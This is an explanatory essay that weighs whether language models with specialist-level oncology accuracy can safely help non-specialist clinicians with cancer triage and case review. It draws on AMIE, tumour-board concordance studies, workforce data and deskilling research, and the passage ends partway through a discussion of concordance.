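# Can language models with specialist-level accuracy safely help non-specialist clinicians with cancer triage and case review?

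## What would the model do, and for whom?

Many of the people who look after patients with cancer, or with symptoms that may turn out to be cancer, are not cancer specialists. They are family doctors, emergency physicians, general surgeons, nurses and, in some countries, clinical officers, who do much of a doctor's work after a shorter training. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now match or approach specialists on some tests of cancer care, and researchers have proposed using them to help these clinicians. *Exploring Large Language Models for Specialist-level Oncology Care* (Palepu, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's research system AMIE on invented breast cancer cases. It suggested that a model with specialist-level accuracy might help local clinicians in remote and rural communities with straightforward questions, or draft responses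 for specialist triage and review. It also noted that AMIE's performance in that role was untested.

Under this proposal, the clinician stays responsible for the patient. A model that treated patients by itself would have different risks.

### From first symptom to follow-up

A woman finds a lump in her breast and goes to her family doctor. Most breast lumps are harmless. The doctor examines her and, with no specialist present, chooses between an urgent referral, a routine referral and another examination in a few weeks. If the doctor decides to wait, no specialist will learn of her case.

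If the doctor refers her, hospital staff take images of the breast and do a biopsy, using a needle to remove a core of tissue. A pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope and, if it is cancer, tests it for the proteins that determine which drugs are likely to work. The team then stages the cancer by measuring the tumour, checking the lymph nodes in the armpit and, if there is reason to, scanning the rest of the body. In a well-staffed hospital, the results go to a tumour board, a meeting of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists who agree a treatment plan. Treatment may combine surgery, radiotherapy and drugs over a year or more, followed by years of follow-up.

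Non-specialists become involved again at several points. One is when a patient on chemotherapy arrives at the emergency department at night with a fever. Chemotherapy can lower the number of white blood cells that fight infection, so an infection that would be minor in someone else can kill her. Another is follow-up. NCCN's *Invasive Breast Cancer* (2025), a patient booklet from an alliance of US cancer centres, asks patients to report headaches, bone pain and breathlessness on walking, any of which may mean that the cancer has returned. These are also among the most common complaints in general practice, and a general practitioner is often the first to hear them.

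The remaining point is the gap between diagnosis and the tumour board, which is widest where the hospital has no board. ASCO AI in Oncology's *ASCO Breakthrough* (2026) reports a case that a panel of experts discussed at a meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. A 34-year-old woman from Haiphong, Vietnam, had rectal cancer with suspicious lymph nodes. Her doctors advised a transfer to a cancer centre in Hanoi, but she insisted on staying near her two young children. The pathologists later revised their report on a tumour feature that helps predict whether immunotherapy will work, and the options widened to transferring her after all, operating locally, starting chemotherapy locally, or giving immunotherapy. In a large centre a board would make that decision, but when a patient will not travel, much of it falls to the local clinicians.

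### Four uses

Under the proposals, the model would help clinicians in four ways. It would answer routine questions, such as whether a patient needs a heart scan before starting a drug that targets the protein HER2 (she does). It would help with triage, which means deciding who needs specialist care and how urgently. It would draft referral letters, case summaries for tumour boards and explanations for patients. It would also review a patient's notes and reports, either to summarise them or to find errors and gaps. In the Haiphong case, for example, it would be useful for the model to notice that the treatment plan still relied on the old pathology report after the pathologists had issued a new one.

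These tasks overlap. A referral letter has to be marked urgent or routine, so a model that drafts the letter may be doing triage even if no one asked it to. A summary that omits a swollen lymph node changes the advice of a specialist who relies on it. Some questions that look routine to the person asking are really about whether to call a specialist.

### Language models and retrieval

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or part of a word in an enormous body of text, which usually includes medical textbooks, journal articles and guidelines. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it reliably responds to questions and instructions. What the model retains from the medical texts is spread across billions of numerical settings, and it generates its answers from those settings rather than by looking up the documents.

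The model writes fluently whether or not the content is right, and Palepu and colleagues warn that plausible but incorrect medical information could mislead clinicians. The model's training text also ends at some date, so its answers may not reflect later changes in medicine.

Retrieval is the usual remedy for the second problem. Before the model answers, a search program finds relevant documents, such as the current guideline or the hospital's own protocol, and adds passages from them to the question. AMIE used a more elaborate version in which it drafted an answer, ran web searches, criticised the draft using the results and rewrote it. Retrieval helps only if the search finds the right passage and the answer follows it. A search on the first treatment for breast cancer could easily return the NCCN booklet's chapter on treatment options, which opens by calling surgery "the main or primary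 treatment". That is true of breast cancer in general but, as shown below, wrong for some patients.

### Treatment guidelines

In a treatment guideline, a panel of experts turns trial results into recommendations for defined groups of patients. The best known in oncology come from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), the alliance behind the patient booklet. Its guideline for clinicians is laid out largely as branching charts. The reader starts with the tumour's size, its receptors and the state of the lymph nodes, and follows the branches to one or more options. Other countries have their own guidelines. The German group AGO grades each option on a five-step scale from "++" (should be done) to "−−" (avoid in any case). NICE, which issues guidance for England, describes its recommendations as its view after careful consideration of the evidence, a description that fits any guideline.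 A tumour board starts from the guideline and departs from it when the patient is too frail for the standard drugs or has already had them.

Guidelines also change quickly, and a clinician who sees two or three breast cancers a year will not have read every version. *NCCN Guidelines® Insights* (2025) describes the fifth version of that year's breast cancer guideline, and by January 2026 NCCN had reached the second version of the 2026 guideline, according to Consultant360's *Timeline Snapshot*.

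### A worked example: should she go straight to surgery?

A physician at a regional hospital sees a woman with a 3 cm breast cancer and an enlarged lymph node in her armpit. The biopsy shows that the cancer is HER2-positive, meaning its cells have too much HER2, a protein that drives growth. About one in five breast cancers are HER2-positive. The hospital has no oncologist, but its surgeon has a free slot next week. The physician asks a language model whether to send the woman straight to surgery.

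In 2026, oncologists would usually give her drugs first and operate afterwards, an approach called neoadjuvant therapy. International guidelines set the threshold at a tumour of 2 cm or more, or cancer in the lymph nodes, according to *Racial and ethnic disparities in neoadjuvant chemotherapy patterns and outcomes* (Jackson, Lei and colleagues, 2025), so she qualifies on size even if the node turns out to be clear. *Neoadjuvant/Adjuvant Treatment of Early-Stage Breast Cancer with SABCS Updates* (Flaum, McShane and Yeung, 2026), a set of teaching slides from NCCN's own congress, and AGO's *Systemic Therapy of Primary Early Breast Cancer* (2026) give the same advice for larger or node-positive tumours. One of the test cases that breast specialists wrote for the AMIE study describes a very similar patient, aged 56, with a 3 cm HER2-positive tumour and cancer confirmed in the nodes. The specialists'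 answer was six cycles of two chemotherapy drugs with two antibodies against HER2 (trastuzumab and pertuzumab), then surgery and radiotherapy, then further drugs chosen according to what the surgeon had found.

That last step is the main reason for giving the drugs before surgery. The pathologist can then see whether any invasive cancer survived the drugs, which nobody could find out if the surgeon operated first. If none survived, the patient continues with the HER2 antibodies, but if some did, she switches to a stronger drug. In the KATHERINE trial, which enrolled patients with surviving cancer, 80.8% of those who switched to trastuzumab emtansine (an antibody with chemotherapy attached) were alive without invasive recurrence after seven years, compared with 67.1% of those who stayed on trastuzumab. Overall survival was 89.1% compared with 84.4%.

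Flaum and colleagues report that invasive cancer disappears completely in 40 to 68% of patients on standard drugs, which leaves roughly a third to 60% with some remaining. Multiplying that share by KATHERINE's difference of nearly 14 percentage points suggests that, for every hundred women who have surgery first, between four and eight will have a recurrence or die within seven years when the switch would have prevented it. This estimate is rough, and only a fifth of KATHERINE's patients had received two HER2 drugs before surgery, as most would today. Still, the loss is serious, and no single physician would notice it from her own patients.

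The order of treatment has been stable for some years, but the drugs have changed. On 15 May 2026 the US regulator, the FDA (2026), approved trastuzumab deruxtecan, a newer antibody carrying chemotherapy, for use before surgery in stage II and III HER2-positive disease and after surgery in patients with remaining cancer. In the trial behind the first approval, invasive cancer disappeared in 67.3% of patients who began with the new drug and in 56.3% of those on an older combination. AGO's 2026 edition rates the same pre-surgery regimen only "+/−", for use in individual cases. A model whose training text ended in 2025 could therefore get the order right but suggest outdated drugs, and even a model with current documents would have sources from two respected bodies that disagree.

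One reason "operate first" would sound reasonable is that most women with breast cancer do have surgery first. In an Italian multicentre study, *Neoadjuvant Systemic Therapy in Early Breast Cancer*, 86.1% of 1,276 patients with stage I to III disease had surgery first, as did nearly two-thirds of those with tumours over 2 cm, counting all types of breast cancer together. Surgery first also used to be normal for patients like this one. Among US patients with stage II HER2-positive cancer who had both chemotherapy and surgery, Jackson and colleagues found that 20.9% received chemotherapy first in 2010 and 86.5% in 2022. A physician who trained before that shift learned something defensible at the time. Even now, AGO notes that survival is similar in either order unless doctors adapt the later treatment to the response. The case for giving drugs first therefore depends on a step taken months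 later in another clinic.

Surgery first is sometimes right in HER2-positive disease. In another AMIE test case, the specialists wanted surgery first for a 57-year-old woman with an 8 mm tumour and clear nodes. They gave the opposite answer for the other patient, who had the same diagnosis, because that tumour was 22 mm larger and had spread to a lymph node.

In a good reply, the model would tell the physician not to book the operation yet and to get the woman seen by a medical oncologist soon. It would hardly need to name a drug. It would mention a biopsy of the enlarged node, since nodes can swell for other reasons, and a small metal marker in the tumour, so that the surgeon can find the site if the drugs make the tumour disappear. The referral matters most. Jackson and colleagues cite a population study of HER2-positive and triple-negative cancers (triple-negative tumours lack HER2 and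 both hormone receptors) in which most of the patients who missed out on drugs before surgery had not seen a medical oncologist before their treatment began.

### Omission and commission

An error of omission leaves out a test, treatment or referral that the patient needed, while an error of commission recommends something that does her more harm than good. "Operate first" is an error of omission, even though it is an instruction to do something. The patient will need the operation anyway, and the harm comes from skipping the oncologist and the months of drugs beforehand. A third AMIE case can illustrate an error of commission. A 59-year-old woman had a mastectomy that removed a 2 mm HER2-positive tumour, and she had no cancer in the nodes. The specialists said she needed no further treatment. A model that proposed a full course of chemotherapy would expose her to infection, nerve damage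 and heart strain for almost no benefit.

Omissions are harder for a non-specialist to catch than strange recommendations. A clinician can see a strange recommendation on the screen and question it. But to notice that a marker clip or a referral is missing, the clinician must already know that it belongs there, and a non-specialist often will not.

### Accuracy, decisions and outcomes

People debating these systems often conflate three claims: that the model is accurate, that clinicians make better decisions with it, and that patients have better outcomes as a result.

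Researchers can measure a model's accuracy outside the clinic by giving written cases to the model and to specialists and having experts mark both sets of answers. "Specialist-level accuracy" means only that the model's answers were as good as those of cancer specialists on that test. If the model correctly tells our physician that drugs should come before surgery, she may still book the surgeon because the slot is free and the patient wants the lump out. If the model is wrong, she may follow it against her own better judgment, which psychologists call automation bias. To learn whether the model improves clinicians' decisions, researchers have to compare clinicians who have it with clinicians who do not.

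A better decision may still not help the patient. If the physician takes the model's advice and refers the woman to an oncologist two hundred kilometres away, she may wait ten weeks for the first appointment and start treatment later than she would have had the operation. Conversely, a model that is unreliable on HER2 drugs might help her a great deal just by prompting the physician to telephone an oncologist before booking the operation.

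## What are the arguments for and against such help?

The main argument for giving non-specialist clinicians a language model is that there are too few cancer specialists, and most of them work in cities and in richer countries. Patients who wait a long time for treatment are more likely to die. So if a local clinician makes better decisions with a model than without one, her patients benefit, even if a specialist would have done better. Opponents mostly accept that there is a shortage, but they doubt that the clinician will make better decisions with the model, and they worry about patients who would otherwise have reached a specialist.

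### The shortage

The poorest countries have almost no oncologists. David Benjamin, an oncologist in California, and two colleagues combined counts from 82 sources and estimated that the world has about 83,000 medical oncologists. About 70 of them work in low-income countries, Benjamin said in Targeted Oncology's *Disparities in Global Oncology Workforce Have Consequences for Cancer Care* (2025). That is one for every 7,160 new cancer cases a year, compared with one for every 256 in high-income countries. Some of the counts rest on expert opinion and others are more than five years old, but only very large errors could account for a 28-fold gap.

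The American shortage is milder. The ASCO Post's *State of the Hematology and Medical Oncologist Workforce in the United States* summarises a study by Kirkwood and colleagues, who counted the oncologists billing Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The number rose from 12,267 in 2014 to 14,547 in 2024, but the older population grew faster, so the number per 100,000 people aged 55 and over fell from 15.9 to 14.9. Only 45% of counties have an oncologist, but 89% of people aged 55 and over live in those counties, and another 10% live in an adjacent county.

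Nearly 14% of Americans live more than three hours from a major cancer centre or its satellite clinics, according to the President's Cancer Panel's *Ensuring a Strong Future for America's Cancer Workforce* (2026). Kirkwood, interviewed for CancerNetwork's *As Late-Career Oncologists Retire, Who Will Fill the Geographic Gaps?*, cited a government projection that by 2037 rural areas will have enough oncologists to meet 29% of demand. For most Americans, the difficulty in seeing an oncologist is the wait or the journey, but some low-income countries have no oncologists.

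Advice cannot relieve some of the shortage. More than 50 million Americans live in counties without a radiotherapy practice, according to ASTRO's *50 million Americans live in counties without a radiation oncology clinic* (2026). *Cancer workforce*, a 2026 Lancet Oncology commission by Hricak, Ward and colleagues, projects a worldwide shortfall of about 100 million staff by 2050, including 65 million nurses and 16 million radiology and pathology specialists. A model may tell a clinician that her patient needs a biopsy, but if her hospital has no pathologist, she may be unable to get it read. The commission also estimates that one in three cancers worldwide goes undiagnosed, and more than 60% in parts of Africa. For those patients, clinicians would need help recognising a possible cancer before they needed help treating it.

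### The cost of delay

*Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna, King and colleagues, 2020), the usual source for the harm of waiting, pooled 34 studies of nearly 1.3 million patients with seven kinds of cancer. For each four-week delay to surgery, the hazard ratio for death was between 1.06 and 1.08, meaning a risk 6 to 8% higher than in patients who did not wait. The paper assumed that this effect compounds, so that a 12-week delay to breast cancer surgery would raise the risk by 26%. With its baseline of 12 deaths per 100 patients without the delay, that is about three more deaths per 100.

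For drug treatment, the ratios ranged from 1.01 to 1.28. The highest was for drugs given before breast surgery, the treatment that the physician with the HER2-positive patient has to arrange. That estimate is one of the less certain ones, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.05 to 1.56 and it changed when the researchers included studies of borderline quality.

Later meta-analyses found the same for some cancers. *Quantifying the impact of treatment delays on breast cancer survival outcomes* puts the ratio for a four-week delay at 1.12 for death from any cause and 1.20 for death from breast cancer. *Treatment delay significantly increases mortality in colorectal cancer* bases its conclusion on 20 pooled studies. But in *No detectable impact of short-term treatment delays on lung cancer survival*, even a 12-week delay had a ratio of 1.01, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.05. One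 possible reason is that doctors treat the sickest lung cancer patients fastest. Those patients die soon despite prompt treatment, which can hide the harm that waiting does to others.

All of Hanna and colleagues' studies were observational, so patients who waited may have differed from those who did not in ways that the researchers could not adjust for. Hanna and colleagues also measured delay from diagnosis or from the end of an earlier treatment, so their figures do not cover delays before diagnosis, such as when a family doctor decides to re-examine a lump in six weeks. Such delays are probably harmful too, but the evidence supports faster treatment of known cancers more directly than it supports better triage of symptoms.

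### The comparison with usual care

Supporters say that where specialists are scarce and waiting is dangerous, a model should be judged against the care the patient would otherwise get. Palepu and colleagues, most of whom work at Google and the rest at the Houston Methodist hospital, make a similar argument. They write that smaller regional providers lack the range of expertise found at a large cancer centre, and that a model could aid these providers and improve the quality of initial triage. Part of their proposal is for oncologists in under-resourced areas, who could check the model's answers much better than a family doctor could. They also say that AMIE, the model they studied, was not ready to give definitive answers.

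The case for such help depends on what would happen to the patient without the model. In one study, AMIE did better than trainees on most criteria and worse than experienced oncologists. Even a flawed model might improve the decision of a doctor who has a trainee's knowledge of cancer and would otherwise decide alone, but it might make the decision worse if an oncologist would see the patient in two weeks. The number of oncologists per county is not enough to determine which situation a given patient is in.

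Usual care can also improve. The President's Cancer Panel recommends partnerships in which a central team of specialists supports many local clinics. Some hold virtual tumour boards, and others use ECHO, a long-running programme of remote mentoring for local clinicians. A health service that could afford either a model or such a network should compare the two. Supporters of the model can answer that a network takes up specialists' time, which is scarce, and that a country with one oncologist can hardly staff a central team.

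Maurie Markman, an oncologist at the City of Hope cancer centre in the United States, makes a case for such help that does not depend on a shortage of specialists. He points out in *How AI Could Help Doctors Across the Cancer Care Team* (Markman, 2026) that patients bring their cancer questions to the family doctor they have known for decades, even when they have an oncologist, whom they may have met only six months ago. The family doctor may not know the answer. In *The Growing Role of AI in Cancer Care* (Markman, 2026), he describes a Medscape survey which found that doctors already ask AI about cancer more than any other disease area, and that many of the doctors using AI were not cancer specialists.

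Markman compares the model to a "curbside opinion", a quick word with a colleague in the corridor. It might remind the doctor that the patient had a heart attack last year, or prompt her to consider genetic testing. He opposes letting the model decide, which he calls "cognitive surrender", and he worries about conflicts of interest among the companies that supply these tools. His case depends on doctors treating the model's answer as they would a colleague's passing remark, but he offers no evidence that they would.

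### Who checks the answer?

Every version of the proposal leaves a clinician in charge, partly so that someone will notice when the model is wrong. That requires some knowledge of oncology, and the clinicians who would gain most from the model have the least. Critics conclude that the safeguard is weakest for the people the proposal is meant to help. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) argues that junior doctors may lack the experience to spot a flawed assumption, so "oversight becomes fragile". Even a family doctor with twenty years in practice may know little more about HER2 drugs than a junior doctor does.

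One argument against such help assumes that non-specialists miss the model's errors. Some evidence from outside oncology supports this. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, physicians with 20 hours of training in AI still reasoned worse when researchers had planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions.

Supporters reasonably reply that the same clinician also makes mistakes when she works alone, and nobody catches those. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one. If the model quotes the guideline's threshold for giving drugs before surgery, the clinician can compare it with the tumour size on her own report, though she would have had trouble finding the passage herself. Omissions are harder to check because they leave nothing to compare. The reply also shows only that the model might do more good than harm. A clinician who was unsure and about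 to ask for help may stop being unsure when she reads a fluent wrong answer, and she would then have been safer without the model.

### Advice written for another hospital

Advice that is correct in Houston can be useless at a hospital that cannot provide the recommended treatment. Palepu and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE had no information about local services or the patient's circumstances, and that they did not explore how practice varies between countries and centres. Suppose a district hospital can give standard chemotherapy but cannot obtain antibodies against HER2. A clinician who follows the specialists' answer might spend weeks looking for the antibodies while her patient goes without the available chemotherapy. This argument assumes that the model lacks the local facts or does not use them.

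In a commentary on the Lancet Oncology commission, Helmut Prosch and Georg Langs conclude that AI developers must work with communities in poorer countries rather than only deploy there what they built for rich ones, according to the Medical University of Vienna's *Cancer Workforce and AI*. They write mainly about radiology, but the same reasoning applies to triage and case review.

The obvious solution is to give the model the local protocol. Perrone, Parisi and colleagues in Rome tested a similar idea in *Head-to-Head Benchmarking of Three LLMs in Endometrial Cancer Decision-Making*, which appeared in ASCO AI in Oncology in 2026. They gave three models 35 invented cases of cancer of the womb lining. They then retested the models on 12 cases that none had got fully right, this time with the complete European guideline in the prompt. Answers with major safety problems fell from eight to none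 for Google's Gemini and from ten to four for Anthropic's Claude, but stayed at five for ChatGPT.

The researchers chose these cases because the models had failed on them, so some improvement was likely on a second attempt anyway, but luck is unlikely to explain the drop for Gemini. The models, tested in March 2026, were also fast, cheaper versions and not their makers' strongest. The practical obstacle may be that many hospitals have no written protocol to supply, or have one that hasn't been updated to match the pharmacy's current stock.

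### Loss of skill

Doctors may also get worse at skills they stop practising. AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?* cites an industry survey in which nearly 75% of clinicians worried about this. The evidence usually cited comes from colonoscopy, where AI tools mark possible growths on the video while the doctor inspects the bowel.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the tool was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

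The study was not randomised, and the two groups of patients differed. One difference strengthens the result, because the later group had more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, and so the detection rate should have risen. However, Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the tool arrived, so the doctors may simply have been busier. Doctors found the same average number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, per examination as before.

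A Norwegian trial has since tested the question more directly. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the tool, while they used it and after its removal. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. The result makes a fall as large as the Polish one look unlikely for them, but the trial could have missed a smaller one. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool. After its removal their rate was 36.3%, which was not clearly better than at the start once the researchers had allowed for which doctor did each examination. The result for this group is less certain because three of its seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations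 in the last phase.

On this evidence, skill loss is a reasonable but unconfirmed worry. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and doctors' reasoning and found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. Both colonoscopy studies concern spotting things on a video, which is very different from asking a language model about a referral. A family doctor could lose the habit of suspecting cancer when a patient mentions back pain, though not skill in choosing HER2 drugs, which she never had. A young doctor who always asks the model first might never acquire that habit, a problem the BMJ article calls "never-skilling". Supporters sometimes reply that a model can teach as it advises, but the Norwegian beginners kept no clear benefit once the tool was gone.

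### The referral that does not happen

The physician in the HER2 example is unsure, and without a model she might have telephoned an oncologist. With one, she gets a clear, well-written answer in seconds, and the call seems unnecessary. If the answer is wrong, the patient loses the one conversation that would have corrected it. Even if it is right about the drugs, the patient may miss out on things the physician did not ask about, such as a clinical trial or a second look at the scan. This objection assumes that many clinicians who consult the model would otherwise have consulted a person. That is plausible in the United States, where nearly everyone over 55 lives in or next to a county with an oncologist, but not in a country that has no oncologists to consult.

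The best reply is that a model can prompt referrals as well as replace them. *Advancing AMIE towards specialist care and real-world validation* (Karthikesalingam and Natarajan, 2024) gives an example from cardiology. Google's researchers simulated a conversation in which a general cardiologist learns from AMIE that a heart-muscle disease can be present without symptoms, so the patient should go to a specialist centre. The example shows only that such advice is possible. A model could increase the total number of referrals and still do harm if the additional patients referred are well while patients with cancer are not referred.

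### The intermediate position

Many who write about these systems would let the model do some tasks and require a specialist to review others. Perrone and colleagues see a possible role for models as supervised aids. Frank Lin, an editor of the journal that published their study, calls specialist oversight "mandatory" before a model's output informs a tumour board's decision. Palepu and colleagues propose drafts for specialist triage and review, which would fit this approach. The Lancet Oncology commission wants AI to support staff under clinical oversight, alongside more investment in primary care, according to King's College London's *Global cancer workforce shortage could reach 100 million by 2050, report warns* (2026).

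If the local clinician provides the oversight, there is still the problem of who can check the answer. Having a specialist do it takes up the time of people who are already scarce. An oncologist in a low-income country who worked 250 days a year and reviewed one draft for each new case would have about 29 to read every day. At ten minutes each, that would take nearly five hours, on top of seeing patients. An oncologist in a high-income country would have about one a day. Full specialist review is therefore practical mainly where the shortage is mild, and elsewhere someone has to choose which cases the specialist won't see.

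One way to decide which advice needs specialist review is by how much harm an error would do. A clinician could act on advice to refer without waiting for review, while a specialist would confirm advice that a patient does not need one. Critics of the model would find this easier to accept, because it guards against clinicians relying on the model instead of referring a patient. It also sends more patients to clinics that are already full, so people with cancer wait longer behind people without it.

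### Facts that would decide between them

Researchers could measure much of what is in dispute. To assess the usual-care argument, they would need to know how many patients now reach a specialist in the places where the model would be used, how long that takes, and what treatment the other patients receive. If nearly all patients in a place see an oncologist within two weeks, the argument is weak there, whatever the national figures are.

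It also needs a comparison of non-specialists with and without the model, both on cases where the model is right and on cases where it is wrong. The critics' argument would be weaker if clinicians caught most of the model's serious errors, or if they missed fewer errors than the model prevented. On referral, researchers should measure how many patients who turn out to have cancer reach a specialist in time, because total referrals could rise while that number fell. The objection about local fit would be weaker if hospitals could carry out nearly everything the model recommended. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to test clinicians without the model after they had used it for a year or more.

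Assessing the intermediate position requires knowing how long a specialist needs to review a draft properly, and that figure is missing. If reviewing takes as long as answering the question from scratch, the scheme saves no specialist time.

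## Have models reached specialist-level accuracy in oncology?

Language models have come close to cancer specialists on some written tests, and in one 2026 study expert reviewers rated the models' plans higher than oncologists' plans. Results vary widely with the type of cancer, its stage and the wording of the question. Few studies gave specialists and models the same task, and many measured only how often a model agreed with a tumour board. A model can agree with the board often and still give some dangerous advice.

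### The AMIE breast cancer study

Palepu and colleagues suggested that a model with specialist-level accuracy could help remote clinics, but the model they tested, AMIE, did not reach that level. They used 50 invented cases, which three breast oncologists in Houston wrote and a fourth checked. Thirty described patients who had not started treatment, and the other 20 were more advanced cases, usually with disease that had progressed despite treatment. AMIE and six doctors had to summarise each case and state whether the patient needed drugs before surgery, an operation, further treatment afterwards, psychological or social support, or genetic testing.

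Two of the doctors were internal medicine trainees and two were oncology fellows in their first year of specialist training. The other two were attending oncologists, fully qualified specialists who treat many kinds of cancer.

AMIE ran on PaLM 2, a language model that Google released in 2023, and had no extra training in breast cancer. It produced each answer through the draft, search, critique and revision steps described earlier. The critique prompt presented the draft as another specialist's work, and the revision prompt attributed the criticism to an expert clinician. Palepu and colleagues chose this method over simpler ones after a separate model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, graded the results on the same 50 cases.

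Five breast cancer specialists marked the final answers using a rubric of 19 questions. For 17 of the questions, marks counted as favourable or unfavourable. The table shows the share of favourable marks on nine of those 17.

| Criterion | AMIE | Internal medicine trainees | Oncology fellows | Attending oncologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary has all necessary information | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
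| Follows the standard of care | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Treatment before surgery | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Surgical plan | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Chemotherapy after surgery | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Hormonal treatment after surgery | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Genetic testing | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Not harmful | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| No invented facts | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

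AMIE beat both groups of trainees on 10 of the 17 criteria and fell short of the attending oncologists on all of them. The score of 0.78 for treatment before surgery matters most to the physician with the HER2-positive patient, because she asked about that treatment. It means that specialists marked more than one in five of AMIE's answers on it unfavourably. The score of 0.76 for "not harmful" means that about a quarter of the specialists' marks indicated some potential for harm. In the 35 cases that called for an operation, AMIE always identified the parts of the pathology report that would reveal surviving cancer. It explained what surviving cancer would mean for later treatment in only 28 of them, although the benefit of giving drugs before surgery depends largely on that explanation.

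Some of the other numbers are hard to believe. No plan from the four trainees counted as harmless, while the two attending oncologists had perfect scores on every measure. Yet the trainees got the surgical plan right about 70% of the time, and some cases had easy answers, such as the 8 mm tumour with clear nodes that needed surgery first. Palepu and colleagues attribute the trainees' results to gaps in their knowledge, which must be part of the explanation.

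The marking may be another part of the explanation. Only one specialist marked each doctor's answer, whereas three marked each of AMIE's, and those three often disagreed about harm. Their agreement was 0.39 on Randolph's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. This means two specialists would agree on about 70% of plans. Specialists who disagree that often would normally object to at least a few of the attending oncologists' plans, however good the plans were.

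Two doctors are also too few to represent a whole grade, since one careless trainee could skew the results for all trainees. None of the six was a family doctor or a nurse. Gemini's automatic marking, which guided the choice of method, often differed from the specialists' marking. Gemini judged AMIE's advice on treatment before surgery favourable in 98% of cases, compared with 78% for the specialists. For advice on radiotherapy after surgery, the figures were 46% for Gemini and 90% for the specialists.

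The study is now mainly of historical interest, because Google has replaced PaLM 2 with several generations of Gemini, and newer models, when asked, give the drug doses and length of radiotherapy that AMIE's plans left out. But it is still one of the few studies in which a model and doctors at several levels of training answered the same oncology questions.

### Comparisons with oncologists and tumour boards

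By late 2025 researchers were testing much stronger models on real patients' records. In *Large language models for breast cancer treatment planning*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 the records of 213 women from a hospital in Inner Mongolia and asked for a treatment plan for each woman. Three oncologists with more than 15 years' experience scored these plans and those made by the women's own doctors, without knowing which was which. DeepSeek's plans averaged 4.91 out of 5, GPT-5's 4.65 and the doctors' 3.82.

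This result favours the models more clearly than any other here, but the comparison was uneven. The doctors had made their plans for patients diagnosed between 2022 and 2024, but the reviewers judged those plans by 2025 guidelines. The doctors also had to work within the hospital's drug supply, insurance coverage and the patient's wishes, while the models had no information about any of these. The prompt asked the models for doses, cycles and precautions, and the reviewers gave marks for completeness, whereas a busy doctor's entry in a hospital record may leave out what colleagues already know. The models wrote better answers by 2025 standards, but this does not show that their plans would have been better for these women.

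*Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* (Asoglu, Kose and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 with the tumour board of a university hospital in Adana, Turkey, on 242 gynaecological cancers. Two oncologists, who did not know the source of each recommendation, gave the board about 94% of the maximum mark and the model about 90%.

More worryingly, when the model received each case three times on the same day, it gave the same core recommendation every time in only 37.2% of cases. The inconsistent answers differed most often over the choice of drugs, followed by surgery. A clinician who asks once cannot see this inconsistency, and an average score of 90% can hide it because two different plans may both score well.

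Two studies from Tuzla come closer to the setting supporters have in mind, because Bosnia and Herzegovina had only 15 oncologists per 10,000 cancer patients in 2019. In *Evaluating the Concordance Between ChatGPT and Multidisciplinary Teams in Breast Cancer*, Umihanic, Osmanovic and colleagues (2025) entered the details of 91 newly diagnosed patients into ChatGPT-4. Four oncologists rated its agreement with the tumour board's plan at 3.31 out of 4 on average, although two of the four sat on that board. Agreement was lower for slow-growing tumours and when the need for surgery or hormone treatment was uncertain.

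*Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026) used the same four-point scale to compare four models' recommendations with the board's decisions on 151 patients. The oncologists disagreed that ChatGPT-4o had matched the board in 5.6% of its ratings, compared with 6.5% for ChatGPT-5 Thinking, 19.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 20.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek came last in Tuzla, though a slightly earlier version had come first in Inner Mongolia, so model rankings evidently do not transfer well from one cancer and hospital to another.

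The gap between models was even wider in Aachen, Germany. Palzer, Genchev and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, gave two models the registration forms of 100 patients whom the hospital's tumor board had discussed. GPT-5.4 matched the board in 80% of bile duct cancers and 66% of hepatocellular carcinomas, the most common type of cancer that starts in the liver. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched it in 56% and 38%, respectively.

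Claude recommended more tests before any treatment in 22 of the 50 bile duct cases, while the board did so in only three. For a clinician in a small hospital, that advice might be prudent, or it might delay the patient's treatment by several weeks. In both cases, it counts as a failure in the matching rate.

### Agreement and correctness

Most of these studies report concordance, the share of cases in which a model's recommendation agrees with that of a tumour board or guideline. Concordance is convenient to measure because boards leave a written decision for every patient, but models with the same concordance can differ in accuracy. Suppose a board makes the right decision for 90 out of 100 patients and a model agrees with the board on 80 of the 100, a concordance of 80%. The model is right for 90 patients if it gives the right answer in all ten cases the board got wrong, but for only 70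 if it repeats all ten mistakes.

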